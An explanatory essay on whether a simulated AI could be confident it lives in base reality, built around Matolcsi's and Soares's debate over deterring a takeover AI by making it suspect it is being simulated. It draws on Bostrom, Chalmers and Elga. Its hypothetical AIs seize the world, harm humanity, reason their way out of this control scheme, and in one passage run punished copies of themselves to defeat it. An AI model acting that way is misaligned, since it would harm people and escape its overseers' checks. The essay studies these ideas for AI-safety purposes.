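# Could a simulated AI be confident that it is real?

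## The scenario and the claim

Several writers on AI risk have proposed a last defence against an AI that seizes control of the world, which is to give it reason to suspect that it is in a simulation and that whoever runs the simulation will reward it for leaving people alive. The defence fails if the AI can reasonably be confident that it lives in base reality, the physical world that no one is simulating, because it then has no reason to try to please simulators. In a 2024 exchange about David Matolcsi's version of the idea, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, claimed that every AI a future civilisation might think of simulating would be confident, "in a certain sense", that it is real. Matolcsi could not see how this affected his proposal.

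### Matolcsi's proposal and its forerunners

Matolcsi published the proposal in September 2024, partly in answer to Soares, who had argued that people with today's technology could never fool a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) into thinking it was in a simulation. Matolcsi agreed, but placed the simulators in the far future. In this scenario, humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, one that shares its makers' aims, and uses it to settle a large part of the universe. Humanity then spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In some of these simulations, an AI with aims of its own takes over, and the simulators watch what it does.

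The simulators hope that the AI will stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise do people no harm. It should then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must act early, before it is clever or well-informed enough to work out whether it is in a simulation, and an AI that starts by testing whether it is in one has already broken the terms. An AI that complies receives some planets in the simulators' own universe, while one that does not can expect, at best, a computer to keep running on. Matolcsi rules out torture as a penalty and wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it exists.

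The simulators cannot intervene in worlds where an AI really does take over, so they can help the people there only through the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. An AI in base reality can work out that civilisations like the one it has just overthrown might run such simulations in worlds where things went better. If it cannot tell whether it is in one, it has a motive to behave as the simulators would like. Matolcsi expects it to take the possibility seriously, because if successful civilisations carry out the plan, there will be more young AIs inside simulations than outside them. Later, as the AI spreads through space, it may grow confident that nobody would bother to simulate so large a world, but by then the rule against harming people will already be in its code.

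The proposal works only if the AI cannot rule out being in a simulation. Only simulated AIs receive the reward, so an AI in base reality that spares the people on Earth gives something up and gets nothing back. If it knew it was in base reality, the proposal would give it no reason to make that sacrifice. The proposal would also fail if every simulated AI could tell that its world was fake, because an AI that found no signs of fakery would then conclude that its world was real. Matolcsi therefore specifies a young AI that could take over a planet but has not had time to build vastly larger minds. If computer simulations were too crude to fool even that AI, he would set aside physical planets where life evolves and builds its own AI. He would have them watched discreetly and, if necessary, give them a sky of fake stars.

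The idea is much older than the exchange. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, credits Rolf Nelson with the most explicit early proposal for influencing a future AI in this way. In 2007 Nelson publicly promised that if a friendly AI came first, he would have it copy the rogue AI that might have come instead and test the copy in a simulation. If the copy destroyed humanity there, it would cease to exist. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure whether it was the original or the copy. In Nelson's example, an AI in 2040 wants only the result of a long calculation and is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to get it. A copy that spared the Earth could finish its calculation. Nelson also made a more ambitious promise to ask the friendly AI one day what he should have promised in 2007, and then to act as though he had promised that. The weak point, according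 to Turchin, is that the rogue AI may doubt that anyone will ever build a friendly AI, that a friendly AI could model it, or that Nelson would have access to one.

*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post on the same idea, notes that the philosopher Adam Elga posed a version of the problem in 2004, with humans in place of AIs. An earlier post on that blog, *Things that could go wrong*, lists ways an AI might be "deterrence-proof", some of which concern its beliefs. Its builders, sure that their own world is not a simulation, might give it that belief as an axiom. An evolutionary process might leave it with the same axiom because acting on it had been useful. Or it might reason about probability in some unsound way that makes it reject the simulation hypothesis. The blog argues that all of these are irrational, because AIs in such a situation would on average achieve their goals better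 if they accepted that they might be simulated. Soares's claim would be a bigger problem for the plan than any of these, because on his account the AI reasons well and so becomes confident that it is real.

Nick Bostrom calls the idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists it among methods for limiting what an AI can do, alongside cutting the AI off from the outside world and setting tripwires that shut it down. The AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. In Bostrom's version, as in Nelson's, the AI's doubt about its situation controls its behavior.

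### Credences, bits and branches

Soares attacks that doubt with an argument about probability and simplicity, set against a picture of the world taken from quantum physics.

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone drawing a card from a shuffled pack should have a credence of 1/4 that it will be a heart. A prior is a person's credence before taking some piece of evidence into account. If one person in a hundred carries an infection, a doctor's prior that a randomly chosen patient carries it is 0.01, which the doctor then raises or lowers after seeing a test result.

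A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one house on a street of eight takes three bits, one to choose half of the street, one to choose half of that half, and one to choose between the last two houses. In general, n bits pick out one possibility among 2ⁿ. The argument uses a simplicity prior, which halves the starting credence in a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe than its rival starts out about a thousand times less credible, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

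Branches come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Soares and Matolcsi both use in their exchange. On this view, when a physical process could go several ways, it goes all of them, each in its own branch of the universe. If a radioactive atom has an even chance of decaying in the next hour, then an hour from now the detector will have clicked in one branch and stayed silent in another, and the physicist in each branch will take her result to be the only one. Branches can have different weights. The theory assigns each branch a number called its amplitude, and the amplitude's squared size is the branch's weight, which serves as a probability. An atom with a 90% chance of decaying therefore produces a branch of weight 0.9 and another of weight 0.1.

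"Tegmark III" is the whole branching universe of quantum mechanics, the third level in the physicist Max Tegmark's classification of proposed multiverses. An AI that looks around and sees Tegmark III, as Soares puts it, has learned enough physics to conclude that it lives in such a universe.

A "high-amplitude ridge" is a ridge on an imaginary map. Each point on the map represents one possible arrangement of all the matter there is, and the height of the ground represents how much weight quantum theory gives that arrangement. Almost the entire map is flat and close to zero, because almost every arrangement is a jumble that no orderly process would produce. Soares calls this flat area the void between branches. The ridges are the histories that grow out of the big bang by ordinary physical steps. Being on one means having the kind of past that we seem to have, some 13 billion years of physics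 taking its normal course.

### What Soares claimed

Soares made the claim in response to an objection from Matolcsi. Soares had first argued that the simulators would have trouble choosing which AIs to simulate, because far more could plausibly arise than they had the resources to simulate, and they would not know which ones really do. He concluded that an AI should think it very unlikely that it is one of the few they picked. Matolcsi replied that the AI does not know which worlds really arise either. The peculiar details of its own world, such as the strength of gravity or the name of the man whose company built it, should therefore surprise it equally whether it is real or simulated, and should not change its credence that it is simulated.

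Soares did not accept the symmetry. A candidate, as the term is used here, is an AI, together with its world and history, that the future civilisation considers simulating. Soares said that each candidate assumes its experiences have a simple explanation. When it looks around, it becomes convinced that it is either in base reality, which he calls "the basement", or in a simulation carefully made to look like base reality. Each candidate is thus "confident that it itself is real, in a certain sense". This is the confidence claim, and it covers every candidate the simulators consider, including those they reject.

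The argument about the claim can be set out as six numbered premises, although 3 and 5 are conclusions drawn from earlier ones.

1. An AI prefers simple explanations of what it observes.
2. The simplest explanation of what it observes is that it has an orderly past, reaching back to the big bang by ordinary physical law.
3. So the AI is either in base reality or in a simulation made to look like base reality.
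4. To pick out one particular simulation takes many extra bits.
5. So the AI is very probably in base reality.
6. Some possible minds would be misled by this reasoning, but we can ignore them, because they do not exist.

The rival to premise 2 is the hypothesis that the AI and its memories formed by chance in the void. The AI would then be a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by random fluctuation whose memories of an orderly past are false. Soares objects that this hypothesis explains nothing, because stating it in full means describing the contents of the mind and its surroundings piece by piece, and those contents are what needed explaining. The orderly hypothesis needs only the laws of physics, a simple starting state, and enough bits to specify which branch the AI is on. An AI that refused to favor the orderly hypothesis would have abandoned simplicity as a guide to belief, and Soares doubts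 that such an AI could kill us.

Soares points out a gap in this argument. No AI inside the universe has the computing power to simulate the universe from the big bang and check that the simulation produces the AI's own experiences. The AI is therefore relying on a hypothesis that would be very simple if a calculation it cannot perform gave the right result. Premise 6 is meant to cover this gap. The misled minds Soares has in mind are AIs that neither physics nor any simulator ever produces, but that would conclude by the same reasoning that they exist. He answers that no such AI exists to make the mistake. He thought this move worked but called it an "inelegant hack", and added that, to his knowledge, nobody yet has a theory of how minds much smaller than the universe ought to reason.

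Premise 4 can be supported with arithmetic. Let c be the AI's credence that it is in base reality. Both hypotheses must specify a branch, but the simulation hypothesis must also specify which of the simulators' possible simulations the AI is in. If the simulators choose among 2ᴺ roughly equally likely possibilities, this takes N more bits, and the AI's credence that it is in a given one of them falls to about c × 2⁻ᴺ. With N at only 20, this is about a millionth of c. The total rises in proportion to the number of simulations, so a thousand would bring it to about a thousandth of c, and the simulators would need around a million to match c. Each additional bit doubles the number needed. Soares thought N was so large that no civilisation would have the resources to run enough simulations to matter. Matolcsi was confident enough of the opposite to offer a $100 bet, to be decided by judges both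 men trusted. The bet never reached the judges, because Soares conceded in the private discussion that followed that part of his reasoning about N had been wrong.

The confidence claim, as Soares worded it, needs only premises 1 to 3 and does not depend on N. In that passage he contrasts a "real" AI with one that exists nowhere. A simulated AI exists on somebody's computer, so it can be confident that it is real in his sense and be right. It could hold that confidence while giving a credence of 0.9 to being in a simulation, and it would then have as much reason as ever to do what the simulators want. Confidence that it is in base reality would defeat Matolcsi's proposal, but for that the AI also needs premise 4.

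## What "real" and "indistinguishable" mean here

Soares never said which sense of "real" he meant, and Matolcsi never said exactly what would make a simulation "indistinguishable" from base reality to an AI. Each word has at least three relevant meanings, and the confidence claim is much easier to defend under some than others.

### Three senses of "real"

An AI is real by location if it is in base reality. No simulated AI is real in this way, however good the simulation.

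An AI is real by history if its apparent past took place, with each stage following from the one before by regular laws. A simulated AI can have such a past. Suppose programmers enter the laws of physics and a simple starting state, then let a computer simulate some 13 billion years, until a simulated species builds an AI. The events in that AI's history books happened, though on a computer. If the programmers had instead started the simulation last Tuesday, with fossils already in the ground and memories in everyone's heads, most of those events would never have happened anywhere.

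In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the objects in a simulated world are real objects made of bits. His argument gives another sense of "real", in which an AI is real if the things around it exist and are mostly as it believes them to be.

Soares's wording best fits the sense of "real" that concerns an AI's history. His candidates leave open whether they are in base reality or in a simulation made to look like it, so they are not confident about their location. His wish to exclude the hypothesis that the AI is a Boltzmann brain also supports this reading. Nobody simulates a Boltzmann brain, so any that exist are in base reality. An AI that rules out being one can conclude that its past took place, but not whether that happened in base reality or on a computer.

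The fit is imperfect, because a simulation that started last Tuesday could look just like base reality. An AI inside it would be wrong about its past, and because it exists, it isn't one of the non-existent AIs whose mistakes Soares thinks we can ignore. Matolcsi's simulators might well start their simulations late, since they mainly want to see what an AI does once it can take over.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that if we are in a simulation, there is a significant chance that it is small or brief. In one of his examples, a simulated city has existed for a century with nothing beyond it. Travelers who leave the city vanish and later reappear with false memories of a trip. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that detailed false memories of a visit to San Francisco require a detailed model of San Francisco,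 and a remembered video call requires something that could have kept up the other end of the conversation. A simulation of one city would therefore soon grow into a simulation of billions of people. Chalmers still thinks that if we are in a simulation, the probability that it is a small one is at least one in ten.

His argument applies only to people and places that someone remembers or has good records of. If an AI had read most of what its civilisation ever wrote, its simulators would probably have had to simulate much of that civilisation, though they would not have needed to simulate the dinosaurs.

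### Chalmers's argument

On Chalmers's view, a woman who has spent her whole life in a computer simulation is right when she thinks she is sitting at a desk, because there is a desk. Philosophers have usually assumed that there is no desk and that she is wrong about almost everything. Chalmers's main argument concerns a brain connected to a simulated world. A shorter version, which he describes in a note, is enough for an AI that is itself part of the program, and it can be set out in five steps.

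1. Suppose that a computation underlies the particles physicists study, much as atoms underlie molecules. There would still be electrons and tables, and we would have learned something new about what they consist of.
2. Suppose that beings outside our space and time created the physical world. Many religious people believe this, and it gives them no reason to doubt that they have hands.
3. If both suppositions are true together, most ordinary beliefs are still true.
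4. If we are in a simulation, both suppositions are true. Someone outside our world set up a computation, and that computation underlies everything we observe.
5. So if we are in a simulation, most of our ordinary beliefs are true.

The shorter version also assumes that a computation can have a mind.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. Chalmers defends this step in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds. He argues that photons are whatever plays the role of photons in physics, such as carrying light from a lamp to an eye. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role, so photons are digital entities. The argument relies on structuralism, the view that a physical theory describes how things are arranged and affect one another, but not what they are in themselves. A faithful simulation has the same structure as the universe it simulates, so a theory that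 is true of one is true of the other.

One objection is that simulating a thing does not produce it, so a simulated world would contain bits but no photons, desks or hands. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate physical space and time could turn out to underlie a real physical world, because it has an element for every particle and those elements change as the particles do. He adds that it makes no difference what the computation runs on or why anyone built it. If physicists found a computation underneath atoms, they would not stop believing in atoms on learning that its makers had meant it as a simulation. But he requires the computation to have the right causal connection to somebody's experiences, so a simulated world that nobody perceives is only a simulation.

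This reply will persuade only people who accept something like structuralism. The philosopher Terry Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that a person in a simulation is wrong to think the things around her have them. Chalmers responds to Horgan in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. He agrees that a simulation lacks space as we naively picture it, but he thinks relativity has shown that our own world lacks it too, and that people in our world still have heights.

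If Horgan is right, a simulated AI is wrong about its past as well as its surroundings. It may believe that the oceans on its planet formed four billion years ago, but there would never have been any oceans. Soares could instead make the weaker claim that the computer passed through a long series of earlier states, which led by simple rules to the present one. That still explains simply what the AI observes, so the rest of his argument could stay the same.

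Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, is willing to grant that objects are real in a perfect simulation that nobody ever leaves, but denies that they are real in a virtual-reality headset. Someone who drinks a virtual Coke in a headset has not had a real Coke, in the sense in which a fake Rolex is not a real Rolex. She can compare it with ordinary Coke because she also lives in a world that has some. In a lifelong simulation, every Coke anyone has drunk is made of bits, so a Coke made of bits is a real one. The candidates have never lived anywhere else, so Koch's objection to headsets does not apply to them.

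An AI can be real in some of these senses and not in others:

| The AI's situation | Is it in base reality? | Did its past take place? | Is it mostly right about its surroundings, on Chalmers's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a planet that nobody is simulating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Built in a simulation that began with a simulated big bang | No | Yes | Yes |
| Built in a simulation that began last Tuesday, with false memories | No | No | Yes |
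| Moved from base reality into a simulation yesterday | No | Yes | No, because its thoughts are still about the world outside |
| Formed by chance, as a Boltzmann brain | Yes | No | No |

The Boltzmann brain resembles a case that Chalmers calls the Chaos Hypothesis, in which a person's experiences are random and uncaused but happen, by a huge coincidence, to form an orderly pattern. Chalmers accepts that in this case the world the person seems to perceive does not exist. He thinks the difference from a simulation may be that nothing explains the order in the person's experience. Soares rejects the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis on similar grounds.

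An AI in a simulation that began with a simulated big bang can therefore be right about its past and its surroundings, and wrong only if it thinks it is in base reality. Chalmers's realism does not help it tell whether it is in base reality, because he holds both that simulated objects are real and that we cannot know we are not in a simulation. Yet Matolcsi's proposal concerns "real" in the sense of being located in base reality.

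### Three senses of "indistinguishable"

Base reality and a simulation may be indistinguishable to an AI because its experiences would be the same in both, because its evidence favors neither, or because working out which one its evidence favors would take more computing power than it has.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. For an AI that wonders whether it is in a simulation, it is the probability of its evidence if it is in a simulation, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it is in base reality. The rule for changing one's mind is

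new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose one coin in a hundred is forged, and the forgeries have the right size, weight and color but are made of an alloy that only a laboratory can tell from the genuine one. A shopper holding a coin would have the same experience whether it was forged or genuine. Her experience therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and her credence that the coin is forged should stay at 0.01. A laboratory test would give her new evidence, with a ratio far from 1. In the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers says that experiments might expose a simulation in a similar way, if they showed that the laws of physics hold only approximately.

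A ratio of 1 means that the evidence doesn't change how likely each hypothesis is, so one can still be much more likely than the other. Chalmers imagines that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms that look exactly like real ones. A visitor who knows this should be 90% confident that the zebra in front of her is a hologram, because its appearance gives her no reason to change that figure.

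Two situations can feel exactly the same even when the ratio is not 1. Suppose 60% of forged coins and 10% of genuine coins reach shoppers through market stalls, and the shopper was given her coin at a stall. Her experience would be exactly the same whether the coin was forged or genuine, but forged coins are six times as likely to come from a stall, so the ratio is 6. Her odds that the coin is forged rise from 1:99 to 6:99, and her credence rises from 0.01 to about 0.06.

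To see how computing power matters, suppose each coin has a very long number engraved around its rim. The mint makes its numbers by multiplying two large primes, while the forgers multiply three. The shopper can read every digit, so she has all the evidence she needs to tell whether a coin is forged. But she would have to break the number into its prime factors, and no ordinary computer could do that in her lifetime by any known method. As far as she can tell, the number is as likely to be the mint's as the forgers', so she treats the ratio as 1.

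The AI that Soares and Matolcsi discuss is in a similar position to this shopper. Both accept that base reality and a simulation may differ in a way the AI lacks the computing power to detect, but they disagree about what it should believe in the meantime. Matolcsi thinks the details of its world should surprise it equally whether it is real or simulated, which amounts to a ratio of 1. Soares thinks it should proceed as if it had done the missing calculation and the result had favored the simple explanation.

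There might also be no difference to find. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that when people ask whether he thinks he is in a simulation, he asks whether they mean one he could hope to learn about by examining the facts. If they do not, every possible observation has a ratio of 1, and more computing power would not help.

### One banknote and the whole print run

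The market-stall example shows that what a shopper can infer from a coin depends partly on how common coins like it are among forgeries and how common they are among genuine coins. The same is true of simulated AIs. Each might look exactly like an AI that could have arisen in base reality, even though the simulators produce some kinds of AI far more often than base reality does.

Suppose forgers print banknotes with perfect paper, ink and watermarks, and give each one a serial number that the central bank could have used. Genuine serial numbers start with each letter from A to J equally often, but 90% of the forged ones start with A. Nobody who examines a single forged note can find anything wrong with it, but a clerk who examines a thousand of them will soon notice that too many start with A.

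Someone who knows both proportions can use a single note's first letter to judge how likely it is to be forged. Suppose half the notes in circulation are forged. Out of every 2,000 notes, 100 of the 1,000 genuine ones and 900 of the 1,000 forged ones start with A. So a note that starts with A has a 90% chance of being forged, and a note that starts with any other letter has a 10% chance. Someone who knows that half the notes are forged, but has no idea which letters the forgers prefer, should stay 50% confident that a note is forged, whatever letter it starts with.

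It is fairly easy to make a simulated mind that resembles a possible real one. Chalmers points out that a simulated human does not have to copy an actual person, only a person who could have existed. Brain cells are noisy, and any of them could easily have fired slightly later, so small timing errors do not make the simulation less human. Simulators can also check their work, and Soares assumes they would discard any AI that could tell from the start that it was simulated.

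To match the distribution as well, the simulators would have to produce each kind of AI in the same proportion as base reality does. Throwing out AIs that can tell they are simulated does not achieve this. For example, the simulators might run too many AIs whose builders resemble the simulators' own ancestors, because those are the easiest for them to imagine, and each of those AIs could still be unable to tell that it is simulated.

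Matolcsi thinks resemblance is enough, and it need not even be close. He imagines that only two AIs exist, one in base reality and one in a simulation. One wants to make paperclips and the other corkscrews, and their code, histories and worlds also differ, but neither can tell which of them is simulated. God explains this situation to both and tells them that if the simulated AI gives up one of its planets, it will get ten in the real world, while the AI in base reality would just lose a planet. Matolcsi expects both to give one up.

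Soares objects to God's part in the story. By telling the AIs that they are the only two, God suggests that each is about as likely to be the simulated one as the real one, much as if he had told someone with a banknote that half of all notes are forged. Without that information, Soares thinks, the mismatch between the two distributions is strong evidence against being in a simulation, though how strong must be calculated from both distributions. In the banknote analogy, he thinks the forgers must pick from an enormous range of numbers, of which the central bank has issued very few. A forged note will then hardly ever carry an issued number, so anyone whose note carries one can be almost sure it is genuine. But the AI, as Matolcsi describes it, has no list of issued numbers to check its own against.

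## Equal credence over situations that feel the same

The strongest case against an AI's being confident that it is in base reality rests on an indifference principle, which many philosophers accept. Under this principle, someone who knows that several individuals are in situations that feel exactly like their own should give equal credence to being each of them. An AI that follows the principle and believes that most AIs in situations that feel like its own are simulated should conclude that it is probably simulated too.

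### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga defends such a principle with a story in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is safe from attack in a battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force then tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

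Elga thinks Dr. Evil should have a credence of exactly 1/2 that he is Dup, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. Both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, so Dr. Evil can no longer use those memories to work out which of them he is. Elga therefore thinks it would be a mistake for him to reason that he knows who he is and doesn't care what happens to any duplicate. The Force cannot reach the battlestation, just as Matolcsi's simulators cannot reach a world where an AI has really taken over, so both have to rely on the other party's doubt about where it is.

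Dr. Evil already knows what the world contains, including one villain on the moon and one duplicate in a laboratory. He lacks a self-locating belief, a belief about which of several places, times or individuals in the world is his own. Elga states his principle in terms of centered worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, and a centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it. It therefore describes a predicament that someone might be in, down to the last detail. Elga calls two centered worlds similar if they meet two conditions:

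- They belong to the same possible world, so they differ at most in which individual and which time they mark.
- The marked individuals are, at the marked times, in states that feel exactly the same, with the same apparent memories.

Elga's principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence.

Elga stresses that the principle would have an absurd result if it did not require both situations to belong to the same world. If some other possible universe contained a brain in a vat with experiences exactly like yours, you would have to think you were as likely to be that brain as an ordinary person in this universe. One possible world can be far more plausible than another, and people may reasonably have very little credence in a world where nearly everything they believe is false. But when both situations are in the same world, the plausibility of that world does not favor either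 of them. Elga borrows an example from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that their experiences come from a program labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man is confident that many of the brains are in exactly his state, Elga thinks he should be confident that he is one of them.

An AI could accept all this and still prefer simple worlds to complicated ones, as Soares thinks it should. But suppose it knows that its world contains three AIs in exactly its state, one in base reality and two in simulations. By Elga's principle, its credence that it is simulated should be 2/3. It cannot use Soares's premise 4, that a simulated AI takes more bits to locate, to lower that credence, because the principle requires it to give equal credence to being each of the three.

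### How Elga gets to one half

Elga begins with a simpler case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he should be unsure what time it is, because he doesn't remember waking before and wouldn't remember it at 2:00 either.

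That leaves open how he should divide his credence. To get an exact figure, Elga imagines a man named Al, whom researchers duplicate while he sleeps. The next morning Al and his duplicate wake in states that feel exactly the same. Elga then adds a coin, with a 10% chance of landing heads, that the researchers toss during the night. They make the duplicate however it lands, and Al knows the whole plan in advance. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes.

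1. His credence in heads should be 0.1, because he knows the coin's bias and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. If he then learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 0.1, because the toss had no effect on the duplication.
3. If he learned instead that he was either Al after a toss of heads or the duplicate after a toss of tails, his credence in heads should again be 0.1.

These claims settle Al's credence in each of the four predicaments he might be in. By claim 2, being Al after heads deserves one-ninth as much credence as being Al after tails. By claim 3, it also deserves one-ninth as much as being the duplicate after tails. So the two tails predicaments deserve equal credence. By claim 1, their credences add up to 0.9, so each is 0.45. Being Al after heads gets one-ninth of that, or 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for being the duplicate after heads.

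| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The coin landed heads | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The coin landed tails | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Al's credence that he is Al comes to 0.5. The coin toss didn't affect the duplication, so his credence should also be 0.5 in the original case, where nobody tosses a coin.

The argument depends on claim 3, which Elga defends with a further case in which the researchers let only one of the two wake up. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the opposite. Whoever wakes up therefore knows exactly what Al is assumed to learn in claim 3. Elga argues that waking up is no evidence about the coin, because someone would wake up in this state whichever way it landed. If Al could trust his memory of being Al, he could conclude with relief that he had escaped the coma. But the duplicate would wake with the same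 memories and draw the same conclusion, and nine times out of ten the duplicate is the one who wakes.

Elga is somewhat uneasy about where his principle leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him and facing torture if they surrendered. He should then have been confident, when he read the message, that he was one of those brains, and refused to surrender. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. A rogue AI might try the same defence by running copies of itself that it would punish for sparing people. Matolcsi's AI has to commit itself early on, so it would have little time to win such a race, but it might expect rogue AIs elsewhere to have run copies too.

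### Simulations that outnumber base reality

The two cases above involve one duplicate each. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considered what to believe if simulated people vastly outnumber people in base reality. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power. He calls such a simulation an ancestor-simulation, and calls a civilisation with technology of this order posthuman. If simulated histories contain on average as many people as real ones, the fraction of people who are simulated is

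f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1).

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, f_I is the fraction of those interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I is the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations, there are 100 simulated histories for every real one, and about 99% of people are simulated. Bostrom expects N_I to be enormous. He concludes that f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one, but does not say which.

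To get from the fraction of people who are simulated to anyone's own credence, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

Someone who knows that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulated should have credence x that they are simulated. This principle applies only if they have no information suggesting that their own experiences are more or less likely than other people's to occur in a simulation. Bostrom supports it by arguing that if nearly everyone is simulated, nearly everyone would win a bet that they are simulated and lose a bet that they are not. He also points out that if everyone were simulated, each person could be certain of being simulated. As the fraction approaches 100%, it would be odd if a person's credence did not approach certainty too.

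Matolcsi argued similarly in his exchange with Soares. He supposed that civilisations succeed in aligning AI in half of all branches, and that each successful civilisation runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. Two branches of equal weight, one where the AI takes over and one where the civilisation succeeds, then contain one real takeover and two simulated ones. Matolcsi concluded that an AI should have a credence of 2/3 that it is in a simulation if it knows only these figures and that it is a young AI on a planet whose civilisation has not spread to other planets.

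The 2/3 figure assumes that the AI knows it does not share its makers' aims. The successful civilisation's AI was also once young and in base reality, so an AI that could not rule out being the aligned one would have to count two AIs in base reality against two in simulations. Its credence that it is simulated would then be 1/2. The credence also depends heavily on how often civilisations succeed. If they align AI in only 1% of branches and run two simulations each, there are 0.02 simulated takeovers for every 0.99 real ones, and the AI's credence drops to about 0.02. Each successful civilisation would have to run 198 simulations to bring it back to 2/3.

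Elga's principle supports the credence of 2/3 only if the real and simulated AIs belong to the same possible world. On the many-worlds view they do, because all the branches exist in one universe. But suppose that only one history happens and it contains only one civilisation. The AI must then compare a world where one real AI takes over with a world where two simulated AIs do, and Elga's principle does not apply across worlds. If the AI gives each world a credence of 1/2, its credence that it is simulated is also 1/2. To get 2/3, it must treat its own existence as evidence for the world with more AIs like it.

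Time raises a similar problem, because Matolcsi's simulators live in the far future. Builes argues in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* that how to apply the principle depends on what one thinks reality includes. Eternalists hold that past, present and future things all exist, much as distant places do, while presentists hold that only present things exist. If a possible world is everything that exists, then for a presentist, an AI in base reality today and an AI simulated millions of years from now never belong to the same world. The principle would then not require a presentist AI to give equal credence to being each of them. Builes notes that one could also take a world to include everything that ever did or will exist, in which case the two AIs would share a world.

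### Whether reason requires equal credence

Elga claims to have proved that a rational person in Al's position must have a credence of 1/2. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that his proof is circular. When Al wakes up in the coma case, he no longer knows who he is, and he knows that his identity depends on how the coin landed. Any opinion he has about who he is should therefore affect his opinion about the coin. If a is his credence that he is Al, before he takes into account that only one of the two woke up, then his credence in heads afterwards should be

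0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

When a is 0.5, this comes to 0.1, as claim 3 requires. But when a is 0.9, it comes to 0.5, because a man who strongly believes he is Al should take waking up as evidence of heads. Claim 3 is true only if Al already thinks he is equally likely to be either man, which is what Elga set out to prove.

Elga replied by email that he could assume claim 3 without defending it, as long as people find it plausible for reasons unrelated to indifference. Azhar and colleagues agree that the argument would then not be circular, but they do not find the claim plausible on its own. They still think equal credence is reasonable when there is no reason to favor either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. Their objection matters more for an AI whose starting credences nobody has chosen with care. An AI that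 starts out 90% confident that it is the original does not violate the laws of probability, so nobody could argue it out of that view by proof alone.

One could still object that the AI's view is strange. Builes imagines two people with the same evidence in two locations, where someone is about to torture the person in one of them. If each thinks he is probably in the safe location, each must also think that the other is probably wrong to feel safe, despite having the same evidence. Someone who gives equal credence to both locations avoids this disagreement. The argument shows that the AI would have to treat itself as special for no reason it could state, though it does not show that the AI is inconsistent.

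In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) doubts that Al should have an exact credence about who he is. Weatherson distinguishes risk from uncertainty, following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, while someone wondering whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century faces uncertainty, because nothing justifies an exact figure. Weatherson thinks Al faces uncertainty about who he is. Al could give being Al a range of credences, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8, and give being the duplicate the same range. He would then treat the two possibilities alike without having a credence of 1/2 in either.

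Weatherson uses this distinction to attack claim 3 as well. In one example, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this, but she knows nothing about horses. At first her credence that the die landed on two is 1/6. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if horse number two won the race. She has no exact credence that horse number two won, so she can no longer have an exact credence about the die either. Weatherson argues that Al is in the same position in the coma case. When Al wakes, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He has no exact credence that he is Al, so he loses his exact credence about the coin.

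Builes replies that the choice of range would be arbitrary. If two people in identical rooms have no reason to choose 0.281 as their credence of being in the first room, they have no reason to choose a range from 0.317 to 0.753 either. The only range that is not arbitrary runs from 0 to 1. But on the usual way of comparing ranges, a person with that range is not more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that she is in the first room, which seems wrong.

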